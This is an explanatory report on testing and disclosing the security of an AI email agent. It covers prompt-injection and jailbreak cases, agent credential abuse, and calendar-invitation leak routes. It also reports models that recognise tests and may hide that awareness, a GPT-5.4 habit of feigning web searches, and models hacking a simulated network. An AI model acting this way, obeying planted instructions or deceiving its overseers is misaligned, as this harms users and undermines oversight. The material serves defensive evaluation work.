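The system prompt can also change the result. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, its consumer website, made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the developer interface with no system prompt. A company that builds its own product through that interface has to write such instructions itself, and it can also write instructions that make the product less secure. If the email vendor's prompt tells the agent to be wary of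 requests inside emails, and the buyer adds "act on customers' requests promptly", an attacker who poses as a customer may succeed more often.

Even a vendor that wants outsiders to test the final version can fail to arrange it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), UK AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak against the model's safeguards for hacking requests in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final ones because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI says that the launch configuration blocked every serious jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and verified. That is good evidence that OpenAI fixed known weaknesses, but UK AISI might still have found new ones with another six hours of testing.

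### Tools, permissions and ordinary software flaws

In July 2025, CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer and websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI, the team found two new, ordinary software flaws and at first judged them useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. The team then combined the flaws with an agent hijack (also called prompt injection), and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have remotely controlled the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

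Conventional software reviewers might have listed these flaws as harmless, and prompt injection testers might have recorded a hijacked agent that could do only limited damage. Finding the danger took a team with both kinds of expertise and permission to attack the finished product. Government specialists achieved the 50% success rate with a polished attack on a version that no longer exists, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often criminals broke into ChatGPT Agent.

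By testing the complete product, UK AISI also found weaknesses it couldn't have found by testing the parts separately. Its work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described configuration weaknesses that let malicious content into or out of the product without triggering moderation. Even a monitor that correctly classifies everything it receives can't protect against content that never reaches it. The email agent could have the same gap, since a filter that inspects every incoming email may not receive the text of calendar invitations.

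Some attacks on agents don't involve prompt injection, so a vendor could correctly report an injection rate of zero for a product that is still vulnerable to them. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension waits for the user to click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check that a person had made the click. Another extension could fake the click with six lines of code and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default and critical when the user had turned on "Act without asking".

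Permissions also determine how much damage one successful injection does. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), which summarises a report in The Decoder, describes an attack by Zenity Labs researchers on agents in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a platform where companies run their own agents. The researchers got one publicly accessible agent to reveal its temporary login credentials, which by default allowed them to read, change and delete every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region. They could also read private conversations and alter other agents' memory. Suppose a company tests each of its ten agents separately and finds that an attacker has a 1% chance of hijacking each one. With permissions like these, an attacker who can reach all ten has nearly a 10% chance of controlling the whole set.

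### Test data and real traffic

Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' queries, whether Kaur measured similarity by the words used or by a language model's representation of meaning.

This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as the rate at which ordinary users will receive harmful replies. But it doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks, because the sample represents ordinary use, and a prompt written to extract dangerous instructions ought to look different from a request for help with a cover letter. To compare the benchmarks with real attacks, researchers would need a large collection of attack traffic, and Kaur knows of no public one. Kaur thinks building one is more urgent than making the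 existing benchmarks bigger.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, is the closest thing to a direct comparison between tests and live behaviour. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. They had a newer model write the next reply, and an automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Once the newer model was in public use, they ran the same grader on its real conversations and compared the rates. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

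For kinds of misbehaviour whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. Within that group, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%, barely better than chance. The simulation's estimates of the rates were usually within a factor of two to five. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

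Williams and colleagues also traced the largest errors mainly to differences between the software used in the simulation and the software in the live product, although they had expected old conversations to be a poor guide to new ones. If the software had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. For the email agent, this suggests that the buyer should reproduce its own filters, tools and settings before putting much effort into perfecting the invented mail.

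These results have limitations. For GPT-5.4, a forecast that assumed no change from the previous model did about as well overall as the researchers' forecast, because many rates barely moved. The researchers work for OpenAI and tested OpenAI's models. Most importantly for a buyer, they measured misbehaviour in everyday chats, not resistance to attack, and they left out business accounts, the developer interface and conversations with attached files. Attackers also change their methods when a defence changes, so past traffic will probably predict their behaviour less well than it predicts ordinary users'.

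The same model can have very different failure rates on different test prompts. GPT-5.5 gave a disallowed reply to about 18% of OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts about harassment. On a sample meant to represent normal traffic, OpenAI estimated the rate at 0.056%, about 320 times lower. OpenAI warns that the first figure doesn't represent average traffic. It expects the rate in production to be even lower than the second, because that estimate leaves out the safeguards around the model.

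### Attackers with more time, and testers with more help

Tests usually stop before a determined attacker would. According to VentureBeat, attackers targeting Claude Opus 4.6 on a desktop without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was still 57.1%.

A successful attack in a test can also overstate the live risk, because testers may have help that real attackers lack. UK AISI had inside information and protection from bans. According to OpenAI, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand how the product worked.

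Account bans can make it much harder to develop an attack. Suppose an attacker needs 100 practice attempts to develop a jailbreak, and each has a 5% chance of getting the account banned. The chance of finishing on one account is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, whereas a tester with no risk of a ban would finish every time. An attacker who can open new accounts and continue from where the last one stopped would need about six on average. That might be a trivial obstacle if accounts are free and a considerable one if each requires a passport and a bank card.

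Banning accounts does less to stop prompt injection than jailbreaks. A person attempting a jailbreak must use an account with the vendor, but a thief can email someone else's agent without one. The thief might practise on their own account, and the vendor could notice, but closing that account after the thief has finished practising wouldn't stop the final email.

To estimate the risk in production, a tester can repeat the most successful attacks as an ordinary outsider would, with bans enforced and no access to internal logs. If an attack still works, the buyer should treat it as an immediate danger. If it fails, the weakness may still be worth repairing, because attackers could learn the internal details they lack from a leak or a former employee.

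### Updates

An update can make a model more capable but easier to hijack. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings before Anthropic added safeguards, although the newer model did better on nearly all tests of ability. GPT-5.5's connector score was also lower than its predecessor's, though Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 two months later. CAISI reports that in the competition with 13 models, more capable models weren't consistently harder to hijack. A buyer therefore can't assume that an upgrade to a more capable model will improve security.

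Behaviour can also change without the announcement of a new model. Williams and colleagues compared weekly misbehaviour rates within each ChatGPT release. For the typical category, the rate varied more within a release than it changed from that release to the next. They can't separate the causes, which include edited system prompts, other adjustments after launch and changes in what people ask. Whatever the cause, a customer's test from March may not describe the product in June, even if the model has the same name.

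Gavish (2026) argues in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't solve prompt injection once and then stop working on it. Gavish works on security at Google, which sells its own email assistant, and the admission is more persuasive because it doesn't help sales.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects a test may behave differently than it would in live use. Apollo Research encountered this problem when it tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. Apollo suggested to the model that a high score might lead its developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. On one task, GPT-5.5 still answered correctly 99.6% of the time, but in 52% of samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test. When Apollo removed the incentive to do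 badly, that figure was 0%. In some samples, the model called the exercise a "sandbagging/deception eval".

The high score is reassuring, but a model that can identify the behavior being tested may avoid it. The 52% rate comes from one condition of one task. OpenAI reports a rate of 22.1% across Apollo's tests, up from 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4. The 52% counts signs of suspicion and doesn't show how often suspicion changed an answer. The task also didn't involve prompt injection, so 52% can't be subtracted from a security score.

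Ordinary tests are easy for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete sessions and asked whether each was a test or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the sessions in every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. It usually relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. But a model that can spot a test when asked won't necessarily think about being tested while it works. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples in two groups of alignment tests, and 0.018% in live use.

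A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal that it suspects a test, as Claude Mythos Preview showed. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned evaluations less often than earlier models. Apollo, quoted by Forkast, warned that the model might be less aware of being tested or might only be showing its awareness less. Forkast prefers the second explanation because the model reasoned more often about how testers would grade it. That is weak support, since Apollo could count this reasoning only because it was visible.

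Evaluation awareness usually makes a system look safer than it is, but it can also make a system look less safe than it is. Some of the models that broke into real organisations in 2026 had misidentified their targets as simulated, and they might have been more careful if they had identified them correctly.

The most practical remedy is to make the test resemble live use. Anthropic launched Petri, an open-source tool for testing how models behave, and has since handed its development to the non-profit Meridian Labs. An add-on called Dish runs Petri's tests with the model's real system prompt and the software that surrounds it in the live product. Williams and colleagues went further with coding agents, using a language model to imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They then asked a judge to pick the real session from each pair. A basic imitation fooled the judge 11.6% of the time.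 When they gave the language model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, records of past tool responses and read-only access to outside services, the imitation fooled the judge 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The buyer can use the same kind of judge on its invented mailboxes. If the judge easily identifies them as fake, the reasons it gives will show what to fix. For example, a mailbox with twelve messages, all from the same afternoon and half about bank statements, does not resemble a real accountant's inbox.

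### Laboratory rates and live attacks

Measurements of real attacks are still scarce. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a web archive that copies two to three billion pages a month. Google's researchers looked for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI", had Gemini judge whether the text was out of place on the page, and then checked the results by hand. Much of what the phrase search found was harmless, including research papers and articles about prompt injection.

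Most of the real injections were pranks, instructions to AI systems that summarise the page, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away. A few aimed to steal data or delete a visitor's files, but they were crude, and the researchers saw little use of the advanced methods that security researchers had already published. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives the rise only as a percentage, so a reader can't tell how common they were.

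The scan missed most social media and didn't cover email. It could also miss injections with unusual wording, which a skilled attacker would be more likely to use. Criminals' interest also seems to be growing. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found injections on live websites at about the same time. By August, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) was reporting that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents this way. Google's description of attackers as unsophisticated may therefore be out of date.

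Google counted injections that people had planted, not agents that read them or obeyed them. A laboratory test does roughly the opposite, because it measures how often an agent obeys and takes the attack for granted. To predict leaks, the buyer needs both pieces:

expected leaks per month = users × hostile emails that reach the agent per user per month × chance that each one succeeds

Suppose the company has 500 employees and each hostile email has a 0.5% chance of success. If two such emails reach each employee's agent every month, the company can expect five leaks a month. If only one agent in a hundred receives one such email a month, the company can expect a leak about every 40 months. The laboratory rate is the same in both cases, but the expected number of leaks differs by a factor of 200.

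None of these studies provides a general factor for converting a laboratory success rate into a live one. One would be of little use anyway, because the number of attacks varies between companies and over time, and each attack's chance of success depends on who the attacker is. The OpenAI study shows that a developer can predict some live rates fairly well when it has millions of real conversations and controls the product. Neither the email vendor nor the buyer is likely to have enough examples of real attacks to do the same, so the buyer has to test the agent in its own system and introduce it gradually.

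### Testing the email agent in stages

The tester repeats the 60-mailbox test in the buyer's own configuration, including its mail filter, shared calendar and standing instructions, and gives the red-teamer time to adapt to it. This time the agent leaks from four mailboxes instead of one, a difference that could be chance. But three of the four leaks began with a calendar invitation, a route that didn't exist in the default set-up, and the red-teamer can reproduce them.

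The limit was one leak, so the agent fails. Under the plan the buyer wrote beforehand, the company may now use the agent only if the user approves every outgoing message. The buyer can try the agent with the calendar disconnected, but it should treat this as a new test with fresh mailboxes and keep the failed result on record. The tester should also check that approval covers every way information can leave the mailbox, because an agent can leak an account balance without sending a message by opening a web link with the balance in the address.

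**Attacking the live system with dummy data.** Until now, the tester has worked on a separate mail server. Next, the company creates accounts for ten fictitious employees in its real mail system, with believable correspondence and invented bank statements. The tester attacks these accounts from the internet, and the company's mail gateway holds back anything the accounts send to an outside address. The accounts have the same permissions as those of real staff, but the shared folders and calendars they can open contain only invented material.

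Testing in production can expose mistakes that would not appear in a copy of the system, such as a filter that someone forgot to switch on for one group of users. It also tests the company's response. If only the head of security knows about the exercise, the tester can measure whether other staff notice a leak and how long they take.

The company releases the agent to 25 volunteers for six weeks, without access to payroll or customer accounts. Few real attacks will arrive during such a small pilot, so it can't measure how often attacks succeed, but it gives the company a first indication of how often they arrive. If nobody sees a hostile email in 150 user-weeks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/150, or 0.02 per user per week. Across 500 employees, that is up to ten hostile emails a week. The bound assumes that the company would have recognised any hostile emails and that they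 arrive independently of one another. Criminals often send emails in waves, so the six weeks could easily fall between two waves.

The pilot is a better test of the approval step, which the company now relies on heavily to stop leaks. An employee who approves forty drafts a day may stop reading them. With the volunteers' consent, the company can occasionally plant a draft that attaches an invented statement to a message for a stranger. If the volunteers approve one in five of these, the approval step would let through roughly one in five real leaks, and perhaps more once employees are used to the system.

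After the wider release, the company puts an invented account number in every user's mailbox and has its mail gateway and web proxy search all outgoing mail and web traffic for those numbers. No legitimate message should contain one, so a match is very strong evidence of a leak, though a thief who steals only real statements won't trigger a match. The company should also log which messages the agent read, what each filter blocked, and when the agent tried to write to a new address.

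A log with no alerts means little unless the company knows that the log works. Each week, the tester sends a decoy employee an attack that ought to trigger an alert. If no alert appears, the company should look for the fault and stop treating the absence of alerts since the last successful check as evidence of safety.

**Retest after named changes.** The company writes down in advance which changes require a new test and how large it should be.

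| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| New model version or reasoning setting | Saved attacks at once, and a full adaptive test before the whole company uses it |
| Filter or other safeguard added, altered or removed | The same attacks before and after, then new ones written for the changed defence |
| Edited system prompt | Saved attacks, including those that nearly worked last time |
| New tool, data source or permission | New attacks through the new route |
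| Published attack on a similar product, or a leak in the company's own system | That attack, adapted to the email agent |
| Three months with no known change | Saved attacks and two days of fresh red-teaming |

The saved attacks are a static test, so passing it isn't enough to approve a new model. But if the model changes every two months and each full test takes two weeks, the red-teamer will spend about a quarter of the year on this one product. The buyer can save money by skipping versions it doesn't need.

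The buyer can test a new version before relying on it only if the vendor cooperates. The contract should require the vendor to give notice before it changes the model, the system prompt or a filter, and to keep the old version available while the buyer tests the new one. If the vendor can't promise this because its own model supplier retires old versions, the buyer can let the agent keep reading and drafting but stop it from sending email or opening links until the new version passes the tests.

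## Reporting the findings so that others can weigh them

In the buyer's own configuration, the email agent leaked fake bank statements from four of the 60 mailboxes. The buyer's insurer and the vendor's other customers may want to use that result, but "4 of 60" on its own would be as little use to them as "0 of 520" was to the buyer. The tester's report therefore has to answer the questions the buyer had to ask the vendor.

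### What to include

Three published lists cover most of the contents. Kaur offers a template of 22 fields for testers to complete when a red-team test finds nothing. OpenAI listed in May 2026 what it thinks outside evaluators should disclose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, from July 2026, comes from a group whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union. Canada's innovation department has added broader advice on disclosure for the same network, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

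| What to report | Details | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the tester set out to learn, and what the result can't support | All four |
| Tested configuration | Model version, settings, tools, system prompt, safeguards | OpenAI, the Network, ISED |
| Dates | When testers wrote the attacks and when they ran them | ISED, for test data |
| Access | What the tester could reach, and what the vendor refused | None of the four |
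| Attacker and budget | Skill, knowledge, tools, attempts, time, cost | OpenAI; Kaur, for the type of attack |
| Counts | Successes and trials in the same unit, and how alike the trials were | Kaur |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or upper bound | Kaur, the Network, ISED |
| Scoring checks | Who or what judged success, and how much a person checked | OpenAI, the Network, ISED |
| Positive control | How often the same attacks beat a system known to be vulnerable | Kaur |
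| Funding and other ties | Who paid, and what other business the parties have | ISED |
| Publication terms | Who could edit, delay or block the report | None of the four |
| Withheld material | What is missing, why, and who has seen it | ISED, in part |

No list is enough by itself. Kaur's template has no field for the model's settings or safeguards, so a tester could fill in every field without making clear which product the results apply to. OpenAI's list covers the configuration and computing budget in detail but doesn't mention success counts or confidence intervals. OpenAI has good reason to stress the budget. When UK AISI raised the computing budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising.

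All four omit what access was refused and what the publication terms were, although both can determine what a reader sees. A tester whose contract makes its terms confidential may need the vendor's permission to report them, and should ask for it before signing.

Kaur and the Network disagree most sharply about interpretation. Kaur wants the tester to name the strongest claim that the test supports. Suppose a laboratory is worried about a harm that occurs about once in 10,000 tries, and it runs 520 prompts without a harmful response. It may claim only that the rate is probably below one in 174, and Kaur thinks it should write that rather than "no harmful outputs were observed". The Network leaves interpretation out of its document, along with red-teaming and tests of safeguards. Kaur's approach is better for buyers, who may otherwise conclude more from a count of zero than the test supports.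 But the template also requires the tester to state how likely danger seemed beforehand and how serious a mistake would be. An insurer may judge both differently, so the tester should report the counts and likelihood ratio separately from any verdict that depends on those judgments.

The Network's advice on keeping records is also useful for red-teaming. The Network advises evaluators to save full logs of both the model and any automated judge, and to record which settings they tried and discarded, so that a reader can find out whether they tried ten set-ups and reported one. It also recommends recording which company served the model, because the same model can perform differently from one provider to another. The Network defines preregistration to include approving a draft of the report before testing starts. The buyer's tester can write the whole report at that stage, with blanks for the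 numbers, which makes it harder to leave out an inconvenient result later.

Published reports have often fallen far short of all these lists. Kaur reviewed nine disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and found only one endpoint with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a binary harm rate, probably the Claude 2 figure of four prompts in 328. None of the nine explained how far the trials depended on one another. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and the documents date from 2023 to May 2025. Anthropic's later cards do better, with counts such as 81 of 129 browser environments, so the finding doesn't describe every developer today.

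### Withholding detail without hiding the evidence

ISED recommends as much openness as possible. The main exceptions are datasets that contain dangerous information, attack methods that would help criminals, and test questions that might end up in a model's training data. Instead of releasing a dangerous dataset, evaluators can explain how they built and checked it, describe its contents in general terms, and perhaps add invented examples.

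ISED also separates three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can see more under controls, and the developer gets the details it needs for repairs. The email tester can tell the public that calendar invitations led to three of the leaks and give the vendor the exact wording of those invitations. The number of attempts and the version tested would rarely help an attacker, so security risk rarely justifies leaving them out.

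OpenAI's exception is wider because it applies to the whole list and covers "any security or confidentiality concerns". A phrase that broad could be used to withhold an embarrassing result as well as a legitimate secret. The tester should give a separate reason for each omission.

If a conclusion depends on evidence that readers can't see, the tester should flag the conclusion, name who has examined the evidence, and explain whether the conclusion would hold without it. METR's account of the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report is a helpful precedent because readers knew what they were taking on METR's word.

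### UK AISI's test of two OpenAI models

A test of models' hacking ability, published on 1 December, shows how much such disclosures can matter. The British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build the network and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

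UK AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. Under that framework, a model can reach this level by devising and carrying out a new end-to-end attack strategy against hardened targets, given only a general goal.

The institute also published several facts that limit this conclusion, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and no security team was watching the network or responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, so they effectively started with a foothold, though they had no login details.

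That error matters for the rating because an attack that starts with a foothold doesn't fully test the "end to end" part of OpenAI's definition. A reader unaware of the error would probably take the result as proof that the models can break in from outside. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. The test also had no defenders, which is another reason not to treat the success rate as a forecast for live networks. But the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models may be capable of more than this test required.

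The counts need similar care. The institute disclosed that an infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra, so a sceptical reader can count that run as a failure and see that the worst possible score was 11 of 12. All the runs took place on one network, so they are strong evidence about that network but much weaker evidence about what share of hardened networks the models could break into.

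Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reached a less alarming result on this point, finding that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both evaluators could be right, since they may have meant different things by "hardened" or given the model different starting access, time or computing power. A reader can't settle the matter without comparing those details.

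Headlines about the test tended to cite its quickest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Constantin also gives the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was 15.4 hours and $168. A tester who wants readers to remember the typical result should put it first.

OpenAI's safeguards were off during the test, so it gives no evidence about how well they work. A company that builds on GPT-6.2 Astra couldn't honestly cite the test as outside confirmation that its product is secure.

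### Private notice, repair and retest

The calendar route may also expose the vendor's other customers. The tester should report it to the vendor privately before publishing anything that would help an attacker, and agree on a publication date so that the vendor can't delay indefinitely.

Sending such a report to the right place can be hard. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products. Nine allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organisations and only three accepted anonymous reports. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model version, how the user accessed it and the user's location, but most forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

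The researchers built an open-source system, also called FLARE-AI, that can send one standard report to several developers and coordinating bodies. That would suit the email agent, because the fault could lie in the vendor's software, the underlying model or both. If the fault lies partly in the model, agents from other vendors may have it too.

Suppose the vendor replies two weeks later that it has fixed the problem. This is a new security claim by the vendor, and it needs its own evidence. The vendor may have blocked one phrase from the tester's invitation and left the route open. OpenAI says it checks GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing. Like any static test, this can't show that a reworded attack would fail. The buyer's tester should therefore do four things:

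1. Run the original attack on the old version, if the vendor still has it, to confirm that the attack still works. Otherwise, an expired link in the invitation could look like a successful repair.
2. Run the same attack repeatedly on the new version. If it used to work one time in ten, it has to fail 29 times in a row before luck becomes an unlikely explanation (less than a 5% chance).
3. Give the red-teamer a few days to find another way in through the calendar.
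4. Send ordinary invitations and check that the agent still handles them.

The published report should record which of these steps someone outside the vendor completed. If no outsider has completed any of them, "Fixed, according to the vendor" is an acceptable entry.

There is little public evidence that developers consistently act on outside findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published at Harvard in November 2026, covers 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. Its researchers identified 179 findings of significant risk in particular models or developers. For 154 of these findings (86.0%), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate.

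Companies may have repaired some of the 86% of flaws that had no documented response. A response counted only if the company described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the outside finding, so quiet repairs didn't count. Some companies may prefer quiet repairs because announcing a repair can draw attention to customers who haven't updated. But outsiders can't check a repair they don't know about, so the figure should still concern a buyer who relies on published evaluations to get products fixed.

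The researchers looked for effects on policy from a wider group of 211 adverse findings and documented some for 40, but only one case involved binding government action. They compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as food, drugs and transport, and concluded that formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond to findings more consistently. The buyer of an email agent can write a simpler version of these procedures into its contract, with a deadline for the vendor's response and a right to retest.

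### A model statement for the email agent

The tester's full report will run to many pages, but a statement like this one could go at the front:

> In October and November 2026, a professional red-teamer tried to make version 4.2 of the email agent send invented bank statements out of test mailboxes. It leaked from 1 of 60 mailboxes with the vendor's default settings, and from 4 of 60 with the buyer's mail filter, shared calendar and standing instructions. The buyer had set a limit of one before testing began, so the agent failed in the buyer's configuration. The red-teamer practised for two weeks on 20 other mailboxes, had time to adapt to the buyer's configuration, and could send each test mailbox up to 20 messages. In the buyer's configuration, one mailbox had leaked after one message, two after five and four after 20, so more messages might have caused more leaks. The 95% upper bound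 is 14.6% of similar mailboxes, for this red-teamer and this budget only. Software searched all outgoing data for the invented account numbers, and a person checked every leak and a sample of the failed attacks. Twice, the agent drafted a message with a statement attached but didn't send it. As a control, the red-teamer attacked a copy from which the vendor had removed one past security fix, and found the flaw. The vendor provided a customer account, the agent's system prompt and a test copy with its filters off, but refused to release another firm's findings from January. The buyer paid the red-teamer, who has no business with the vendor, a flat fee. The vendor could correct factual errors in a draft but couldn't block publication. Three of the four leaks began with a calendar invitation. This statement omits the wording because criminals could reuse it, but the vendor has a copy and the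 buyer's insurer has read it. The red-teamer notified the vendor on 16 November, and on 30 November the vendor said it had repaired the fault. Nobody outside the vendor has tested the repair, and the buyer's staff must approve every message the agent sends.

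## Deciding how far to trust the result

Suppose the vendor now reports that it ran 1,000 new attacks on the repaired agent and none succeeded. Nobody outside the company has checked this. The report is still evidence, but the buyer should rely on it less than on a result from the buyer's own tester. The more likely the vendor was to report a clean result even if the agent were unsafe, the less the report should reassure the buyer.

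### Passes that would have happened anyway

Let *w* be the chance that the vendor would have reported a pass whatever the truth. The attacks might have been too weak to break anything, or the vendor might have run several tests and published only the clean one. Otherwise, the test was sound. A sound test passes an unsafe system with probability *b* and an acceptable one with probability *a*, so the likelihood ratio of a reported pass is

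[*w* + (1 − *w*)*b*] / [*w* + (1 − *w*)*a*]

This table uses invented inputs. A sound test passes 5% of unsafe systems and 95% of acceptable ones, and the buyer starts with even odds that the system is acceptable. The last column shows results for a flawless test, which passes every acceptable system and no unsafe one.

| *w* | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the system is unsafe after a pass | The same with a flawless test |
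|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 13% | 9% |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 23% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 35% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 48% | 47% |

The ratio can never fall below *w*, because the top of the fraction is at least *w* and the bottom is at most 1. If *w* is 0.5, extra trials cannbring the chance that the system is unsafe below 33%. Cutting *w* to 0.1 lowers the chance to 13% with the same imperfect test. The earlier calculation about a red-teamer with a one in five chance of missing everything used a *w* of 0.2.

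The model is an illustration, and *w* is a judgement that nobody has measured for vendors of email agents. Two sensible people might set *w* at 0.3 and 0.6, which would give a 26% and a 39% chance that the agent is unsafe. At either value, the vendor's figure doesn't settle whether the agent is safe.

### When a perfect record is a bad sign

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) studied the same problem in legal evidence, archaeology and cryptography. They found that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach, and that confidence can fall as more evidence agrees.

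This can happen in a security test too. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time against an unsafe agent and 0.1% of the time against an acceptable one, and *w* is 0.1. If the agent was equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable before testing, 520 trials without a successful attack leave a 14% chance that it is unsafe, but 5,000 leave a 49% chance. An acceptable agent should have failed about five times in 5,000 trials, so no failures at all suggests that the attacks weren't working, and three would have been more reassuring.

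Research on software reliability supports this. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that a growing run of clean tests can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence if they think the tests might be correlated. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), concludes that the assessor needs other evidence to rule out the bad reasons for seeing no failures. It makes an exception for systems that might have no faults, since a fault-free system would produce a long clean run. A simple rule in code that blocks all mail to new addresses might qualify, but a language model's judgement about which emails to trust wouldn't.

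### What an outside check is worth

An outside check is useful to the extent that it lowers *w*. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that the vendor's attacks were too weak, a 20% chance that the vendor would have published the result only if it was a pass, and a 10% chance that a fault in the software or scoring hid successful attacks. If these are independent, *w*, the chance that at least one is true, is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.5.

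| Check | What it removes | *w* afterwards | Chance that the system is unsafe after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled outsiders write and adapt their own attacks, and prove them on a positive control | Weak attacks | 0.28 | 25% |
| The vendor publishes the plan first and commits to publishing any result | Selective publication | 0.37 | 29% |
| Outsiders rerun the vendor's test from scratch | Faults in running and scoring | 0.44 | 33% |

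Even a check that works perfectly deals with only one of the three problems, so much of the doubt remains. To get *w* down to 0.1, the buyer would have to reduce the chance of each problem to about 3.5%.

A methodology review lowers *w* only if the vendor acts on it, and the email vendor didn't. None of these checks protects much against a vendor that sets out to deceive. Brundage and colleagues note that audits in general have a weak record of detecting fraud.

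### Evidence from retested defences

When a vendor reports a near-zero attack success rate from fixed attacks, past retests, including Nasr and colleagues' retest of 12 published defences, support a high *w*. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attack software that learned over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that held was a filter in ordinary code that checked each reply before delivery, and none of 15,000 attacks got past it.

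The buyer can therefore choose a lower *w* for a claim about a hard limit than for a claim about a model's judgement. Progent, the permission system that held up in a retest, is another example of a hard limit. However, Narisetty and colleagues found that with Progent, the agent's average score on its ordinary tasks fell from about 45% to 26%.

The share of retested defences that broke is still a poor estimate of *w* for any one product. Researchers choose which defences to attack, and a broken defence makes a more interesting paper, so selective publication probably affects their published results too.

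### Evidence from other industries

Medicine has the most evidence on whether results favour whoever pays for them. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, found that company-sponsored drug and device studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. The sponsored studies did no worse than the others on standard checks for bias, and did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). A study can therefore pass these checks and still favour its sponsor. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often, which is a reason to read a vendor's results table before its summary.

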